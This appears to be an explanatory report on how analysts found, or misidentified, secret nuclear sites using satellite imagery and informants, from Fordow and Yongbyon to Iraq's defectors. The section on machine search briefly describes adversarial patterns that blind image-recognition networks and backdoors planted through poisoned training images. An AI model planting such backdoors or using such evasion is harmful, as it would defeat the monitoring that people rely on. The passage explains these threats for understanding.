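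When the news broke, the public knew only that the plant was inside a mountain near Qom. Outside analysts immediately began looking for it, and their search is a small test of how much a rough location helps.

Ogle Earth, a blog about satellite mapping, searched for the plant by looking at where DigitalGlobe had taken its satellite pictures. Most came in long strips, so an isolated square suggested that a customer had ordered a picture of that spot. Two areas around Qom had attracted such orders repeatedly. One was a missile test site with no mountain nearby. The other was a mountain about 35 kilometres north-north-west of the city, with two parallel roads running straight into it. Ogle Earth chose the mountain, which was the wrong one. The method could only show where other people had been looking, and they might have been wrong or interested in something else.

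The same day, the Institute for Science and International Security identified two candidate sites in *Satellite Imagery of Two Possible Sites of the Qom Enrichment Facility* (2009). Both were tunnel complexes inside military compounds, 30 to 40 kilometres from Qom and about 22 kilometres from each other. The eastern site was Fordow, and the other was the blogger's mountain.

The best clue was how the sites had changed over time. In *Iran nuclear site candidate satellite images from 2009* (2009), the blogger laid the institute's recent pictures over older ones in Google Earth. The western site looked much the same as it had four years earlier, but the eastern one had changed greatly, so the blogger now favoured the eastern site. On 27 September, after buying a picture taken the day before, the institute also called it the most likely location in *New Satellite Imagery of Suspected Gas Centrifuge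 Site Near Qom, Iran* (2009).

The searchers narrowed a circle with a radius of 40 kilometres, or about 5,000 square kilometres, to two places within a day and to one within three days. But they already knew that an enrichment plant existed and that it was in a mountain. One of the blog's readers posted coordinates within about 200 metres of the institute's and remarked that the place looked like "a massive arms depot" because of the bunkers around the mountain. Western intelligence agencies had reportedly made a similar mistake.

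### The letter and the inspection

In a letter of 21 September, Iran said it had decided to build a pilot plant to enrich uranium to no more than 5 percent, and promised more information later. American, British and French officials, who had been preparing a presentation for the IAEA since the summer, delivered it that week.

American officials told reporters that Iran had written the letter because it had learned that the plant was no longer secret. This was probably less certain than they made it sound. *Public Points for Qom Disclosure*, another American paper released at the time, says only that fear of exposure "may have" prompted the letter. The intelligence agencies' draft reply in the question-and-answer paper was "We do not know." Porter concluded that the agencies had no idea why Iran had acted, but they may have had a suspicion that they could not explain without revealing how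 they watched Iranian officials.

Inspectors entered the plant on 26 and 27 October. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009), it would hold about 3,000 centrifuges in 16 cascades, groups of machines piped together so that each stage further enriches the output of the one before. No centrifuges had arrived, but their mounting pads and much of the piping were in place. The agency added that several governments had given it extensive information about the plant's design, which was consistent with what inspectors saw.

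This match is the best public evidence that someone had obtained inside information. American officials gave the figure of 3,000 on 25 September, more than three weeks before Iran submitted its design information, and no satellite could have counted centrifuge positions under a mountain. Unlike the newspaper accounts of Akbari, this evidence does not depend on anonymous officials' memories, but it does not show whether the details came from a person, stolen records or a hacked computer.

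### Iran's account of the timing

Iran told the IAEA in a letter of 28 October that it had originally prepared the tunnel as one of the "contingency centers" for various organisations, in response to growing threats of attack. Iran said the Atomic Energy Organization had asked for one of these centres as a reserve enrichment plant because Natanz was among the threatened sites. By this account, the organisation received Fordow in the second half of 2007, began building then, and expected to start operating the plant in 2011. Its head, Ali Akbar Salehi, reportedly gave a different date, saying that it had taken over an ammunition dump in 2008.

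The date construction began mattered because of the rule on declaring new plants. In February 2003, Iran had agreed to report them as soon as it decided to build them. On 29 March 2007, it announced a return to the looser six-month rule that had applied when it began building Natanz. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad said Iran had given 18 months' notice and deserved appreciation, according to Crail's *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed*. The Americans replied that construction had begun before March 2007, while Iran still accepted the stricter rule.

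Satellite images could help settle this, but the gaps between their dates limited the precision. Brannan first placed the start of the new work between January 2006 and June 2007. He used another image to shorten that period by a little over four months in *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date*. There was no sign of building work on 10 June 2006, but by mid-June 2007 construction materials and what may have been a cement store stood near the entrances. He thought from the quantity of materials that work had started at least several weeks earlier, and possibly months.

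This makes Iran's claim that construction started in the second half of 2007 unlikely. It does not prove the American claim, because Iran changed its position on 29 March, within Brannan's one-year window. The IAEA's commercial images are more useful, as they showed construction between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006 onwards. Together with Brannan's June 2006 image of a quiet site, they suggest that work resumed in the second half of that year, before Iran changed its position. But images cannot show when Iran decided to install centrifuges, and Iran could still say that the first months of work were for an ordinary bunker.

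Porter defended Iran's version by pointing out that the American estimate of November 2007 mentioned no such plant, but the estimate reflected only what American analysts knew about what Iran was building. His argument about motive was better. American aircraft carriers were gathering in the Persian Gulf in early 2007, and an Iranian politician said at the time that information about nuclear sites could help the Americans attack them.

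The IAEA rejected this as an excuse for keeping the plant secret. It held that Iran could not drop the stricter rule on its own, and that the declaration was therefore late even if work had begun when Iran said it did. The agency's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, said Iran was "on the wrong side of the law", though Global Issues' *New Doubt Cast on U.S. Claim Qom Plant is Illicit* (2009) argues that Iran had a legal case.

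### What the stolen archive added

In early 2018 Israel seized a large collection of Iranian nuclear records. On 30 April its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, displayed one of them, a drawing of an underground plant. The Institute for Science and International Security's *It Fits Qom Site Layout* compared the drawing with Fordow's tunnel entrances. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research group, published a fuller study, *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir*, in 2019.

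According to this study, Fordow began as a project called Al Ghadir, part of a plan to build five nuclear weapons that missiles could carry. Work on the site started as early as 2002. Under a draft agreement, the Defence Ministry would enrich uranium from 3 percent to more than 90 percent, and the Atomic Energy Organization would handle the earlier stage. Starting with slightly enriched uranium would have roughly tripled the plant's output, to enough for at least one or two bombs a year.

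If the records are genuine, the pictures from 2004 and 2005 showed an early stage of the enrichment plant, not, as Brannan had thought, an ordinary military tunnel that the atomic agency later took over. He had dated the second round of building carefully, but he could not tell from the images what the first round was for.

A forger could have copied the layout from satellite pictures published in 2009, so the match between the drawing and the tunnels does not prove the archive is authentic. A photograph of the support buildings under construction, which the study dates to 2004 or earlier, would be harder to fake. But the records do not cover the plant after Iran reorganised its weapons programme in 2003, so they cannot establish the plant's purpose when the West exposed it.

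For that later period, the study relies on inspectors' observations that the IAEA did not publish in 2009. In one of the two halls, the Iranians were removing pipes and cutting away rock to enlarge the area where uranium enters the cascades. They said they had forgotten to paint the ceiling and needed larger heating ovens. Some inspectors suspected the hall was meant for uranium already enriched to about 20 percent. Such material must be kept in small containers to prevent an accidental chain reaction, so it needs less room. The study notes that some evidence contradicts this interpretation.

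Iranian officials drew the opposite conclusion from the unusual layout, according to a diplomat quoted in the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility*. They said they had changed the number of centrifuges in each cascade to fit the available space, and that this showed nobody had designed the tunnel for enrichment. Iran still denies that it ever meant to make weapons-grade uranium there.

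The archive may also help explain the plant's size. Everyone agreed that it was too small to fuel a power station, but *Figuring Out Fordow*, from the Federation of American Scientists, argued that it was also too small to be much use for weapons. It suggested that Iran had planned several secret plants and that Fordow was the only one discovered. A supply of enriched uranium from elsewhere would make a single small plant more useful, though Iran could still have planned others.

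According to the study, Western intelligence probably knew nothing of Al Ghadir before 2018. Akbari reportedly began spying in 2004 and had worked for Shamkhani, the defence minister named in the draft agreement. If the study is right, even he either did not know the plant's origins or did not pass them on.

In June 2025 Israel bombed power and ventilation systems serving Fordow and Natanz, and American aircraft then attacked with heavy bombs, according to Jewish World Review's *Operation Narnia details*. The encyclopedia article *Fordow Uranium Enrichment Plant* cites two analysts who judged from satellite images that Fordow was probably out of operation. The IAEA could not verify the full extent of the damage, however, and Reuters reported in September 2026 that the agency had made no progress in Iran.

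## Sites first noticed from above

Satellites photographed Al Kibar and Fordow years before analysts could work out what either was for. In North Korea, South Africa and China, analysts learned much more from imagery alone. These three countries provide the strongest cases against the claim that imagery merely confirms what insiders reveal, but they are not ideal tests of it because they mostly had no duty to report what they were building.

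### North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon

The North Korean reactor that Syria's resembled stands at Yongbyon, about 85 kilometres north of Pyongyang. American satellites had photographed the area for nearly two decades before work on the reactor became visible. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, declassified pictures show that North Korea began building a nuclear research centre there between June 1963 and July 1964. The centre grew out of scientific cooperation with the Soviet Union, which supplied its first, small reactor. CSIS's *Yongbyon Declassified Part VII* describes an April 1972 picture showing barracks and newly surfaced roads around the Soviet-supplied reactor and its laboratories.

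The journalist Don Oberdorfer wrote in his history *The Two Koreas* that in April 1982 an American satellite photographed what looked like the vessel of a second, larger reactor. The CIA's *North Korea: Nuclear Reactor* dates from the same year. By 1984, in Oberdorfer's account, the pictures also showed a stack, a cooling tower and power lines. The North Koreans had not hidden any of these, and the satellites had photographed the stage of construction that they later missed at Al Kibar.

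No defector or agent is known to have pointed the Americans to the new reactor, but they hardly needed one because they already knew that Yongbyon was North Korea's nuclear centre. Noticing a new building at a place under regular watch is much easier than finding a plant that could be anywhere in a country. The reactor was also not an undeclared site, because North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1985 and listed the reactor when its inspection agreement took effect in 1992.

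The suspected waste stores at Yongbyon are a better test, because North Korea did not declare them. In 1992 the IAEA's samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. In February 1993 the agency's board saw satellite pictures of two places that might hold the waste from this work. No insider is publicly known to have revealed them, although the samples had given analysts a reason to look. North Korea refused the inspection that could have established what was there.

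Analysts were much less successful at detecting enrichment at Yongbyon. In November 2010 North Korean officials showed a centrifuge hall to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory. Satellites had photographed the building many times, but outside experts had not publicly identified it as an enrichment plant.

Analysts have been quicker to identify a newer building nearby. CSIS (2026) traced its construction from mid-December 2024 and identified generators, fuel tanks and cooling units in an image from April 2026. The IAEA believes the building is another enrichment plant. In 2025 the agency's head said it resembled a plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang, so by then analysts had an example to compare it with.

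### The test site in the Kalahari

On 6 August 1977 the Soviet embassy in Washington delivered a message from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to President Jimmy Carter. Brezhnev wrote that South Africa had a nuclear test site and asked for "energetic efforts" to stop it from becoming a nuclear power, according to the National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa's Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023). The Americans replied that they had no evidence of preparations for a test and asked for the site's coordinates.

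They changed their minds within a week. On 13 August, Farley (1977) told his superiors at the State Department in *The South African Nuclear Test Issue* that the Soviets were probably right, though he did not expect to learn enough to be certain soon. The next day, the State Department (1977) told France that "technical intelligence" had confirmed that the facility existed. Richelson (2006), in *U.S. Intelligence and the South African Bomb*, attributes the confirmation to an American reconnaissance satellite.

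Lawrence Livermore Laboratory's *South Africa Motivations and Capabilities for Nuclear Proliferation* (1977), a top-secret study later declassified, gives the fullest account of what the pictures showed. A 10-metre steel tower stood over a hole up to 2 metres wide, and a screen 3.8 metres high formed a square around it. About a kilometre away, a drill rig was sinking another hole. The site also had a concrete pad under a plastic bubble, a 72-metre antenna, a camp for 100 to 150 people and an airstrip.

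The Livermore analysts compared these features with what other uses would require. A missile site would have had propellant stores and assembly buildings, but no hole under the launch tower. A mine needed an ore body, and there was no sign that anyone had mapped one. The holes were too wide for exploration and too narrow for extraction. The support camp looked much like the one India had used for its nuclear test in 1974. The analysts concluded that South Africa was probably preparing an underground test site, but they could not rule out a dummy built for political effect. The South Africans had made no attempt to hide the site from aircraft or satellites, and the analysts thought they might have wanted someone to find it.

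The identification was correct, but the analysts badly underestimated the depth of the shafts. They counted 31 sections of steel casing at the drill rig, each 2.5 metres long, and inferred a hole 77.5 metres deep. From the size of the tower, they estimated that the other shaft was no more than 150 metres deep. A 20-kiloton explosion, which they considered a normal size for a first test, must be buried under about 270 metres of earth to be contained. In Arms Control Wonk's *Geolocating the Kalahari Test Site* (2015), Lewis points out that the casing only lined the loose sand near the surface, and that the drillers had continued into granite without it. The IAEA later measured the shafts at 216 and 385 metres.

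A second Livermore study, from 1978, came much closer by using information that was not in the pictures. A published geological survey gave the thickness of the sand. The drillers had ordered six sets of cutters for granite and returned one unused, and each set could drill at most 30.5 metres. The greatest possible depth was therefore

75 + 5 × 30.5 ≈ 227 metres

The study put the shaft at the drill rig between 169 and 227 metres deep, a range that includes the measured 216.

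### Did a spy tip off the Soviets?

The discovery is usually credited to a Soviet satellite, Cosmos 922, which photographed the site on 3 and 4 July 1977. A second satellite then took a closer look. But the Soviet Union also had a human source in South Africa, Dieter Gerhardt, a naval officer who spied for Soviet military intelligence for about two decades until his arrest in 1983. In an interview reported in *Treasons of conscience* (Bergman, 2000), Gerhardt said he arranged a visit to the test site, photographed it and sent everything to Moscow.

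Bergman attributes the Soviet leaders' alarm to both Gerhardt and the satellites, but does not say when Gerhardt visited. The Wilson Center's *Spies in South Africa* says a satellite found the site first and a naval officer then confirmed it on the ground. Nongqai, a South African publication, says Gerhardt's report came first and led the Soviets to move a satellite over the site. None of these accounts cites a dated Soviet document. A press report from the time, *S.A. action eases East-West strain*, adds only that Brezhnev's message did not name its sources.

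South African counter-intelligence began looking for a leak after the Soviet message, so it evidently suspected a human source. Gerhardt was on the first list of suspects, but the investigators removed him after deciding that he could not have had access to some of the material. He told Bergman that he routinely broke into other officers' safes. If the investigators were right that Moscow had details from documents, it knew more than its satellites could have shown. That does not establish which source came first, so the Soviet discovery is not safe evidence against the claim that insiders supply the first lead.

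The Americans got their first lead from a Soviet message, but they seem to have identified the site from their own pictures. The Livermore study refers to photography from 4 July, a month before Brezhnev wrote. If this photography was American, analysts may have had the site on film without noticing it. History News Network's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR* also suggests that the United States had similar images before the message.

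South Africa did not test a bomb there. It had not yet joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it had no duty to report the test site. The pictures also revealed little about the rest of the programme. Eight months after the discovery, American agencies wrote in *South Africa's Nuclear Options and Decisionmaking Structures* that they were "still far from certain what the South Africans are up to". South Africa built six bombs in the 1980s, and Richelson's documents show that the Americans did not know how far the programme had got.

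### China's missile silos

In 2021 private researchers found 320 new silos for nuclear missiles in northern China, more than twice as many as Russia has in operation. Korda (2026) describes how in *Eyes in the Sky*. His colleague Hans Kristensen, of the Federation of American Scientists, had come across a short video of a military exercise on Chinese state television. He matched the landscape to commercial satellite images and found a training area of about 1,000 square kilometres that nobody outside government had publicly identified. China was building new types of silos there under inflatable domes, like the ones that cover tennis courts in winter.

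The domes protected the work from desert weather and hid it from satellites, but they were easy to recognise. Within about a month, Korda and other researchers used them to find three more fields, where the silos stood about 3 kilometres apart in a regular grid. The American military command responsible for nuclear weapons soon all but confirmed the finds.

The private researchers got their first lead to the training area from the video, and then their first lead to the three fields from satellite images, which they also used to identify the silos. They had no help from an insider or stolen records. The American government may have learned of the fields differently. In a 2021 article for Good Authority, a political science site, Milonopoulos and Lin-Greenberg judged that it had probably known about them long before and kept quiet, perhaps to protect its sources.

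The silos are good evidence of what imagery can do, but weak evidence of how well it can catch a state that is cheating. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises China as a nuclear power, and no treaty limits its silos. A government trying to hide an illegal plant would be unlikely to put up hundreds of identical domes in a desert. China may even have wanted satellites to see the silos. Some analysts suspected a shell game, in which China would move a smaller number of missiles among many silos so that an enemy had to target them all. Pictures of closed silos cannot show how many contain missiles.

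### Dimona, photographed early and understood late

Israel built its reactor at Dimona in open desert too, but the American government took more than two years to recognise it. U-2 spy planes photographed the construction in 1958. Israeli officials described the site as a textile factory and later as a metallurgical laboratory. The government concluded that it was a reactor only in December 1960, after an American nuclear scientist returned from Israel with suspicions and military attachés took photographs from the ground.

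It is unclear whether the pictures were insufficient or officials ignored them. Dino Brugioni, a CIA photo interpreter, said decades later that he and his colleagues had suspected a reactor early on, and that President Eisenhower had shown little interest when he saw the images. If Brugioni remembered correctly, the analysts had identified the reactor from above but could not persuade anyone to act. An official review in 1961 found that American agencies had received enough scattered reports to recognise the project sooner. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not exist yet, and Israel has never joined it.

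### Pickaxe Mountain

For about six years, analysts have watched Iran build a tunnel complex under Pickaxe Mountain, just over a mile from Natanz, but they still do not know its purpose. The first lead was public, as the IAEA says Iran has announced plans for nuclear-related work there since 2020 (Cook, 2026, *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*). FDD's *Iran Continues Work at Key Nuclear Site, Violating U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026) notes that Iran has described the complex since 2021 as a centrifuge factory, but that Western intelligence agencies suspect Iran is also building an enrichment plant there.

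An enrichment plant and a workshop at Pickaxe Mountain would look much alike from above, since the halls lie up to 100 metres down in granite. Under its basic safeguards agreement, Iran would have to report an enrichment plant, but not a workshop that handles no nuclear material. The images therefore cannot establish whether Pickaxe Mountain is an undeclared site.

They do show that Iran values it. CSIS compared pictures from 30 June and 30 September 2025 and found that Iran had built a security wall around the whole site and extended two of the tunnel entrances. In *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026), Bermudez found more construction there in 2026 than at any earlier time. The latest image in his study dates from 9 August, according to CP24's *Surge in construction at suspected Iran nuclear site* (2026).

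In late November 2026 Iran was still keeping inspectors out and said there was no nuclear activity in the complex. President Trump said the United States would "definitely hit Pickaxe Mountain" if it resumed attacks on Iran, but had not recently seen "any real activity" there. Trump and Bermudez could both be right, because the work may have stopped after August or moved inside the mountain.

The same week, the Institute for Science and International Security published images of another Iranian tunnel site, near Behjatabad, midway between Pickaxe Mountain and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. Visible building work began in December 2025, and by 24 November 2026 the site had at least four active tunnel entrances, a perimeter wall and several checkpoints. The institute wrote that it could not rule out a nuclear purpose. Sam Lair, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, thought it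 might be a missile base, because the entrances resemble those at other Iranian bases. Satellite images had revealed the site within a year, but its purpose was as uncertain as Fordow's had once been. American analysts had guessed wrongly about tunnels before, at Kumchang-ri in North Korea.

### What makes a site easy to find

The sites that analysts recognised from above had visible features that their purpose required. A missile silo has to open at the top, a deep test shaft needs a drill rig, and a reactor like Yongbyon's needs a stack and a way to get rid of heat. A builder can hide such features, as Syria did, but only with a lot of extra work. A centrifuge plant doesn't need any comparable feature that would identify it from above.

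New construction is easier to notice on open ground. In a desert, a road or a square of fencing stands out against the sand, and there are few other buildings nearby. In an industrial suburb, the same fence would be one of many. But open ground does not make it much easier to identify what is being built, as the case of Al Kibar shows.

Repeated construction makes sites easier to find and identify. Once Kristensen had identified one group of domed silos, other researchers knew what to look for. Each new field also made the identification more certain, since hundreds of identical structures in a grid are unlikely to be anything ordinary. A state that builds only one secret plant gives analysts no earlier example to learn from, unless it copies a foreign design.

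### Searching by machine

Satellites now take more pictures than people can examine. Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024) estimated that commercial satellites took sharp images of millions of square kilometres every day, while one analyst could review about 100 square kilometres. Software could already find simple objects such as ships and aircraft, but no automatic method could yet tell whether a site was making nuclear weapons, because the signs are subtle, differ from one plant to another and are often deliberately hidden.

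The best-known experiment in searching a wide area targeted Chinese anti-aircraft missile sites, which are easier to find than undeclared nuclear sites. In 2017 Richard Marcum, Curt Davis and colleagues at the University of Missouri trained neural networks, programs that learn from examples, to recognise the missile sites, then used them to search about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China. Analysts checked only the places the software marked as likely. They found the sites in 42 minutes with about 90 percent accuracy, the same accuracy they achieved in 60 hours when searching the whole area by eye.

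Missile sites suit this method very well because they have a distinctive layout and China has built enough of them to supply training examples. The analysts without software covered about 1,500 square kilometres an hour, far more than Stanford's estimate for a whole day, presumably because they were looking for one familiar pattern. No comparable set of examples exists for secret enrichment plants, and even a small error rate would produce many false alarms in a search of an entire country.

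More recent work has added other kinds of data. The Stanford group tested heat images from a commercial satellite launched in 2023 and concluded that a dormant North Korean reactor was probably running again. Korda described in 2026 how analysts now combine detection software with radar, which works at night and through cloud. A satellite passes over a place twice on the same path, and a computer compares the radar echoes. The echoes differ where the ground has changed, such as where a heavy vehicle has driven over a dirt road, even if an ordinary photograph shows nothing. This method could reveal that someone is using a tunnel, but not for what purpose.

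Automated search also gives a builder new ways to hide a site. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) draws on a growing body of experiments in deceiving such systems. In some, researchers printed a pattern calculated to confuse a neural network and placed it on or beside an object, which the software then failed to detect. Other researchers planted a "backdoor" by tampering with the training images, so that the network made mistakes whenever a chosen mark appeared in a picture. A person might well notice an odd pattern on a roof, but would not see it if the software had already discarded the image.

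States can also adapt in simpler ways once they know what analysts look for. Defense One's *Today, Everyone's a Nuclear Spy* reported in 2019 that the detail visible on Google Earth had apparently led China to conceal some military facilities better. After a researcher measured a North Korean bomb using objects in the background of a photograph, the next warhead picture North Korea released showed the warhead in an otherwise empty room.

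## False leads from informants and from imagery

In 1998 some American analysts concluded from satellite pictures that North Korea was digging a hall for a secret reactor at Kumchang-ri, in the north-west of the country. American experts who went inside the next year found empty tunnels. Analysts misread imagery again before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when defectors' stories seemed to support their interpretation. In 2015 an Iranian exile group announced that Tehran had an underground enrichment plant, but outside analysts used satellite pictures to argue against the claim.

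### The empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

Satellites first photographed tunnels and pipelines under construction at the site in 1989, according to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*. Suspicion grew when analysts learned that the military construction crew working there had also built Yongbyon. The amount of excavated soil suggested room for a reactor or a reprocessing plant, and some analysts thought the dams and pipelines would supply cooling water. FAS's *Kumchangni* cites South Korean reports of a high-voltage wire around an artificial lake and a large military guard. The excavation supposedly measured 400,000 cubic metres, enough for a reactor of about 200 megawatts.

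Analysts may not have relied on pictures alone. Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 17 August, 1998* (1998) summarises the New York Times article that broke the story that day. Officials told the newspaper that satellites had photographed thousands of workers digging into the mountain, and they mentioned other intelligence that they would not describe. They had no evidence that anyone had begun pouring cement for a reactor.

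The suspicion threatened the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea had frozen its work at Yongbyon in 1994 in return for fuel oil and two new power reactors. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) insisted that North Korea was cheating. Sandy Berger, President Clinton's national security adviser, recalled its analysts saying that the roads were typical of a nuclear site and the hole was perfectly suited to a reactor, according to CNN (2013). Another senior official could easily think of innocent explanations for almost all of this evidence, and the CIA was also more sceptical than the DIA.

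Froscher (2019), a former CIA analyst, suggests in *North Korea's Nuclear Program* that the DIA's earlier beliefs influenced its reading of the pictures. The agency's director had told Congress in 1994 that North Korea would continue its weapons programme whatever it signed. Froscher warns that people who firmly believe in a hidden programme are likely to find signs of one even if it does not exist. Quinones, a former North Korea desk officer at the State Department, gave a reason for caution at the time in *North Korea's Underground Construction*. He knew from his visits that the country put many kinds of facilities underground. As with Iran's tunnels, most of the sites that looked suspicious from above probably had nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

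North Korea first demanded $300 million for a visit, then agreed in March 1999 to accept help growing potatoes, according to the Arms Control Association. The United States also sent food but insisted that this was humanitarian aid, so estimates of the price vary. CNN puts it at 100,000 tons of potatoes, Froscher at 400,000 tons of food, and NTI at 600,000 tons, worth about $300 million.

The 14 Americans who visited in May 1999 spent two days underground, measuring and filming all the tunnels in the main complex. Almost all were still bare rock, and nothing suggested that anyone had ever installed equipment, according to the State Department's report in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999). The lack of equipment did not settle the matter, because the department's spokesman had said that it was too early in construction to expect any, according to Disarmament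 Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999). The measurements were better evidence because, according to FAS, they showed that the tunnels were the wrong size and shape for a reactor like Yongbyon's and poorly suited to reprocessing, though North Korea could have adapted them with substantial changes. The US State Department's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000) reports that a second team found the site unchanged a year later.

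Outsiders still do not know what the tunnels were for. NTI cites a North Korean officer who said they vented fumes from an underground uranium plant about 30 kilometres away, which would need an extraordinarily long duct. His account is also third-hand, since Chinese officials questioned him before sending him back to North Korea, and South Koreans later read a translation of the Chinese report.

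The United States had spent nine months and much diplomatic effort on a mountain excavation that held no nuclear facility. Gary Samore, a White House official who had urged Berger to take the matter seriously, called the episode the biggest mistake of his career as a civil servant. CNN reports that it left many officials cautious about later intelligence on North Korea. That caution was risky because North Korea was pursuing enrichment by then.

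### Counting trucks in Iraq

After American forces failed to find the weapons they had expected in Iraq, President George W. Bush appointed the WMD Commission to find out why. Its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) called American intelligence "dead wrong" in almost all its pre-war judgments about Iraq's unconventional weapons. One of the report's clearest examples of a mistake with imagery concerns chemical weapons, but analysts could make the same mistake at a nuclear site.

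In October 2002 American agencies estimated that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons and had added much of its stock within the past year. They relied mainly on pictures of trucks at about 11 sites. The most important clue was a distinctive tanker, the "Samarra-type" truck, which had often accompanied chemical weapons in the 1980s and during the Gulf War. The whole argument depended on the analysts' inference that the tankers meant chemical shipments. They reasoned that so many shipments meant the army already had the weapons, and that Iraq must therefore have restarted production.

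The analysts believed that this traffic had increased from March 2002. But in the same month the United States began photographing Baghdad and suspected weapons sites more often. Its coverage of Iraqi weapons targets more than doubled over 2001 and 2002. The number of times a satellite can be expected to catch a truck at a depot is

number of pictures × share of the time a truck is there

If a tanker is at a site one day in ten, 10 pictures will show it about once and 30 pictures about three times, even though the Iraqis have changed nothing. Analysts can correct for this by dividing the sightings by the number of usable pictures, but they also need earlier pictures for comparison. They had no baseline for the Al Musayyib barracks, one of the most important sites. Satellites had not photographed it regularly before, because nobody had connected it with chemical or biological weapons.

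The commission found that many analysts did not know about the new schedule and that the people running the satellites had not explained it properly. It wrote only that the apparent increase "may have been" due, at least in part, to the extra pictures, but Porter, in a later article on American estimates of Iran, presents that explanation as established fact. The schedule cannot explain why analysts thought the trucks carried chemical weapons in the first place.

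After the war, the American agency that analyses satellite imagery looked again at Al Musayyib, using information from the site's former commanders, and concluded that the activity was ordinary maintenance and supply work. The Iraq Survey Group investigated the 11 sites and searched the two most suspicious in depth, but found no chemical weapons at either. The commission suggested that analysts should have considered whether the tankers were there to supply water or put out fires.

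### The Iraqi defectors

The engineer who fled Iraq in 1991 told the truth about its calutrons, but several defectors who came forward before the 2003 war were wrong or lying. In December 2001 the New York Times published the story of Adnan Ihsan Saeed al-Haideri, who said he had renovated secret nuclear, chemical and biological weapons sites in underground wells, in private villas and beneath a Baghdad hospital. The Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted American help to overthrow Saddam Hussein, had arranged the interview. American officials took al-Haideri back to Iraq in 2004 to point out the sites, but found no evidence of weapons work.

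Khidhir Hamza was a physicist in Iraq's bomb programme before the Gulf War. He left the country in 1994, and eight years later, in July 2002, he told a Senate committee that Iraq could have enough uranium for three bombs by 2005. The WMD Commission reports that investigators found no evidence that Iraq had tried to rebuild its ability to make nuclear weapons after 1991. Such stories helped to persuade the public, but the American agencies' nuclear case relied more on Iraq's purchases of aluminium tubes, which they took for centrifuge parts but which Iraq wanted for rockets.

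Another defector, a chemist, claimed that Iraq had built a combined nuclear, biological and chemical weapon. Analysts recognised this as absurd. They also doubted his story that mobile laboratories had made tons of VX, a nerve agent, but they accepted his claim that Iraq had learned to keep VX stable. One analyst who reviewed his reports after the war said that "half seems credible and half seems preposterous". The CIA broke off contact with him in March 2003, after he failed an examination, and later judged him a fabricator. His reports were not all withdrawn until February 2004.

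The chemist had already told his story to two other intelligence services before he approached a third, which asked the CIA for help. If all four had circulated it without naming him, a reader could have mistaken one man for four witnesses. If an analyst starts with even odds that a secret plant exists, and a report of it is three times as likely if the plant is real than if it isn't, one report raises the probability to 75 percent. Three independent reports raise it to about 96 percent (odds of 3 × 3 × 3, or 27, to 1), but three copies of one man's story should leave it at 75 percent.

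A single source can also seem like several when he reports on several subjects. One source cited by the commission reported on Iraq's nuclear, biological, chemical and missile programmes. Iraq kept these programmes strictly separate, so his wide knowledge should have raised doubts. But American analysts in each field saw only the reports on their own subject and did not realise that the same man was supplying the others. His information was also second-hand, from people he did not identify.

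Informants may exaggerate because they want asylum, money or a change of government. The best-known fabricator of the period, an Iraqi code-named Curveball, sought asylum in Germany and told German intelligence about mobile biological weapons laboratories. In 2011 he admitted to the *Guardian* that he had invented the story to help bring down Saddam Hussein. Sources who sell information are tempted to make things up when they run out of facts, because otherwise they stop earning. The commission called the chemist "something of an 'information peddler'".

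A source's motives, such as wanting asylum, are a reason to look for evidence that the source could not have influenced, but they do not show that the story is false. The engineer in the 1991 case asked for asylum, and his account was correct.

### Why the sources failed to correct each other

Analysts could have used the pictures of Iraqi depots to test the defectors' stories, and better human sources could have explained the trucks. But the analysts already believed that Iraq had the weapons, so they interpreted both kinds of evidence to fit. The belief had some basis. Iraq had hidden weapons programmes before, and the commission thought it reasonable to suspect that it still had some chemical weapons. But according to the Carnegie Endowment's *WMD in Iraq*, American agencies told Congress in 1999 that new work "must be regarded as likely" even though they had no direct evidence of it.

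Porter describes this as reversing the burden of proof. CIA weapons analysts told the commission that only specific information from a well-placed, reliable human source could have convinced them that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme. Such a source would have been hard to find. A defector can describe a plant where he worked, but few people in a secretive state know enough to say that no plant exists anywhere.

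Analysts also found ways to keep doubtful reports. One source said that a castor oil factory could make sarin, a nerve agent. The analysts knew that castor beans yield ricin, a different poison, so they decided he must have meant that the factory could make both. Curveball's story about biological weapons made some of them more confident about chemical weapons, even though the story contained no evidence about those. When they could not find the factories, they could attribute this to Iraqi concealment, so almost nothing in the pictures could count against the theory.

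Inspectors provided a better check because they could visit the sites. The IAEA returned to Iraq in November 2002, and on 7 March 2003 its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later.

### Lavizan-3

On 24 February 2015 the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI), the exile group that had announced Natanz in 2002, said it had found another secret enrichment site, which it called Lavizan-3. The Washington Times (2015) reported the group's claim that Iran had been using advanced centrifuges deep beneath the north-eastern suburbs of Tehran since 2008. Jafarzadeh, the group's spokesman, credited highly placed sources inside the government and showed reporters satellite pictures from Google Maps, according to Space Daily's *Iran opposition unveils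 secret Tehran nuclear site*. He said Iran had built the underground laboratories between 2004 and 2008.

The pictures showed that the buildings existed, but not that anything was under them. Iran was then negotiating limits on its nuclear programme with six countries, and evidence of cheating could have wrecked the talks. The exiles had reason to oppose a deal that would relieve the pressure on the Iranian government.

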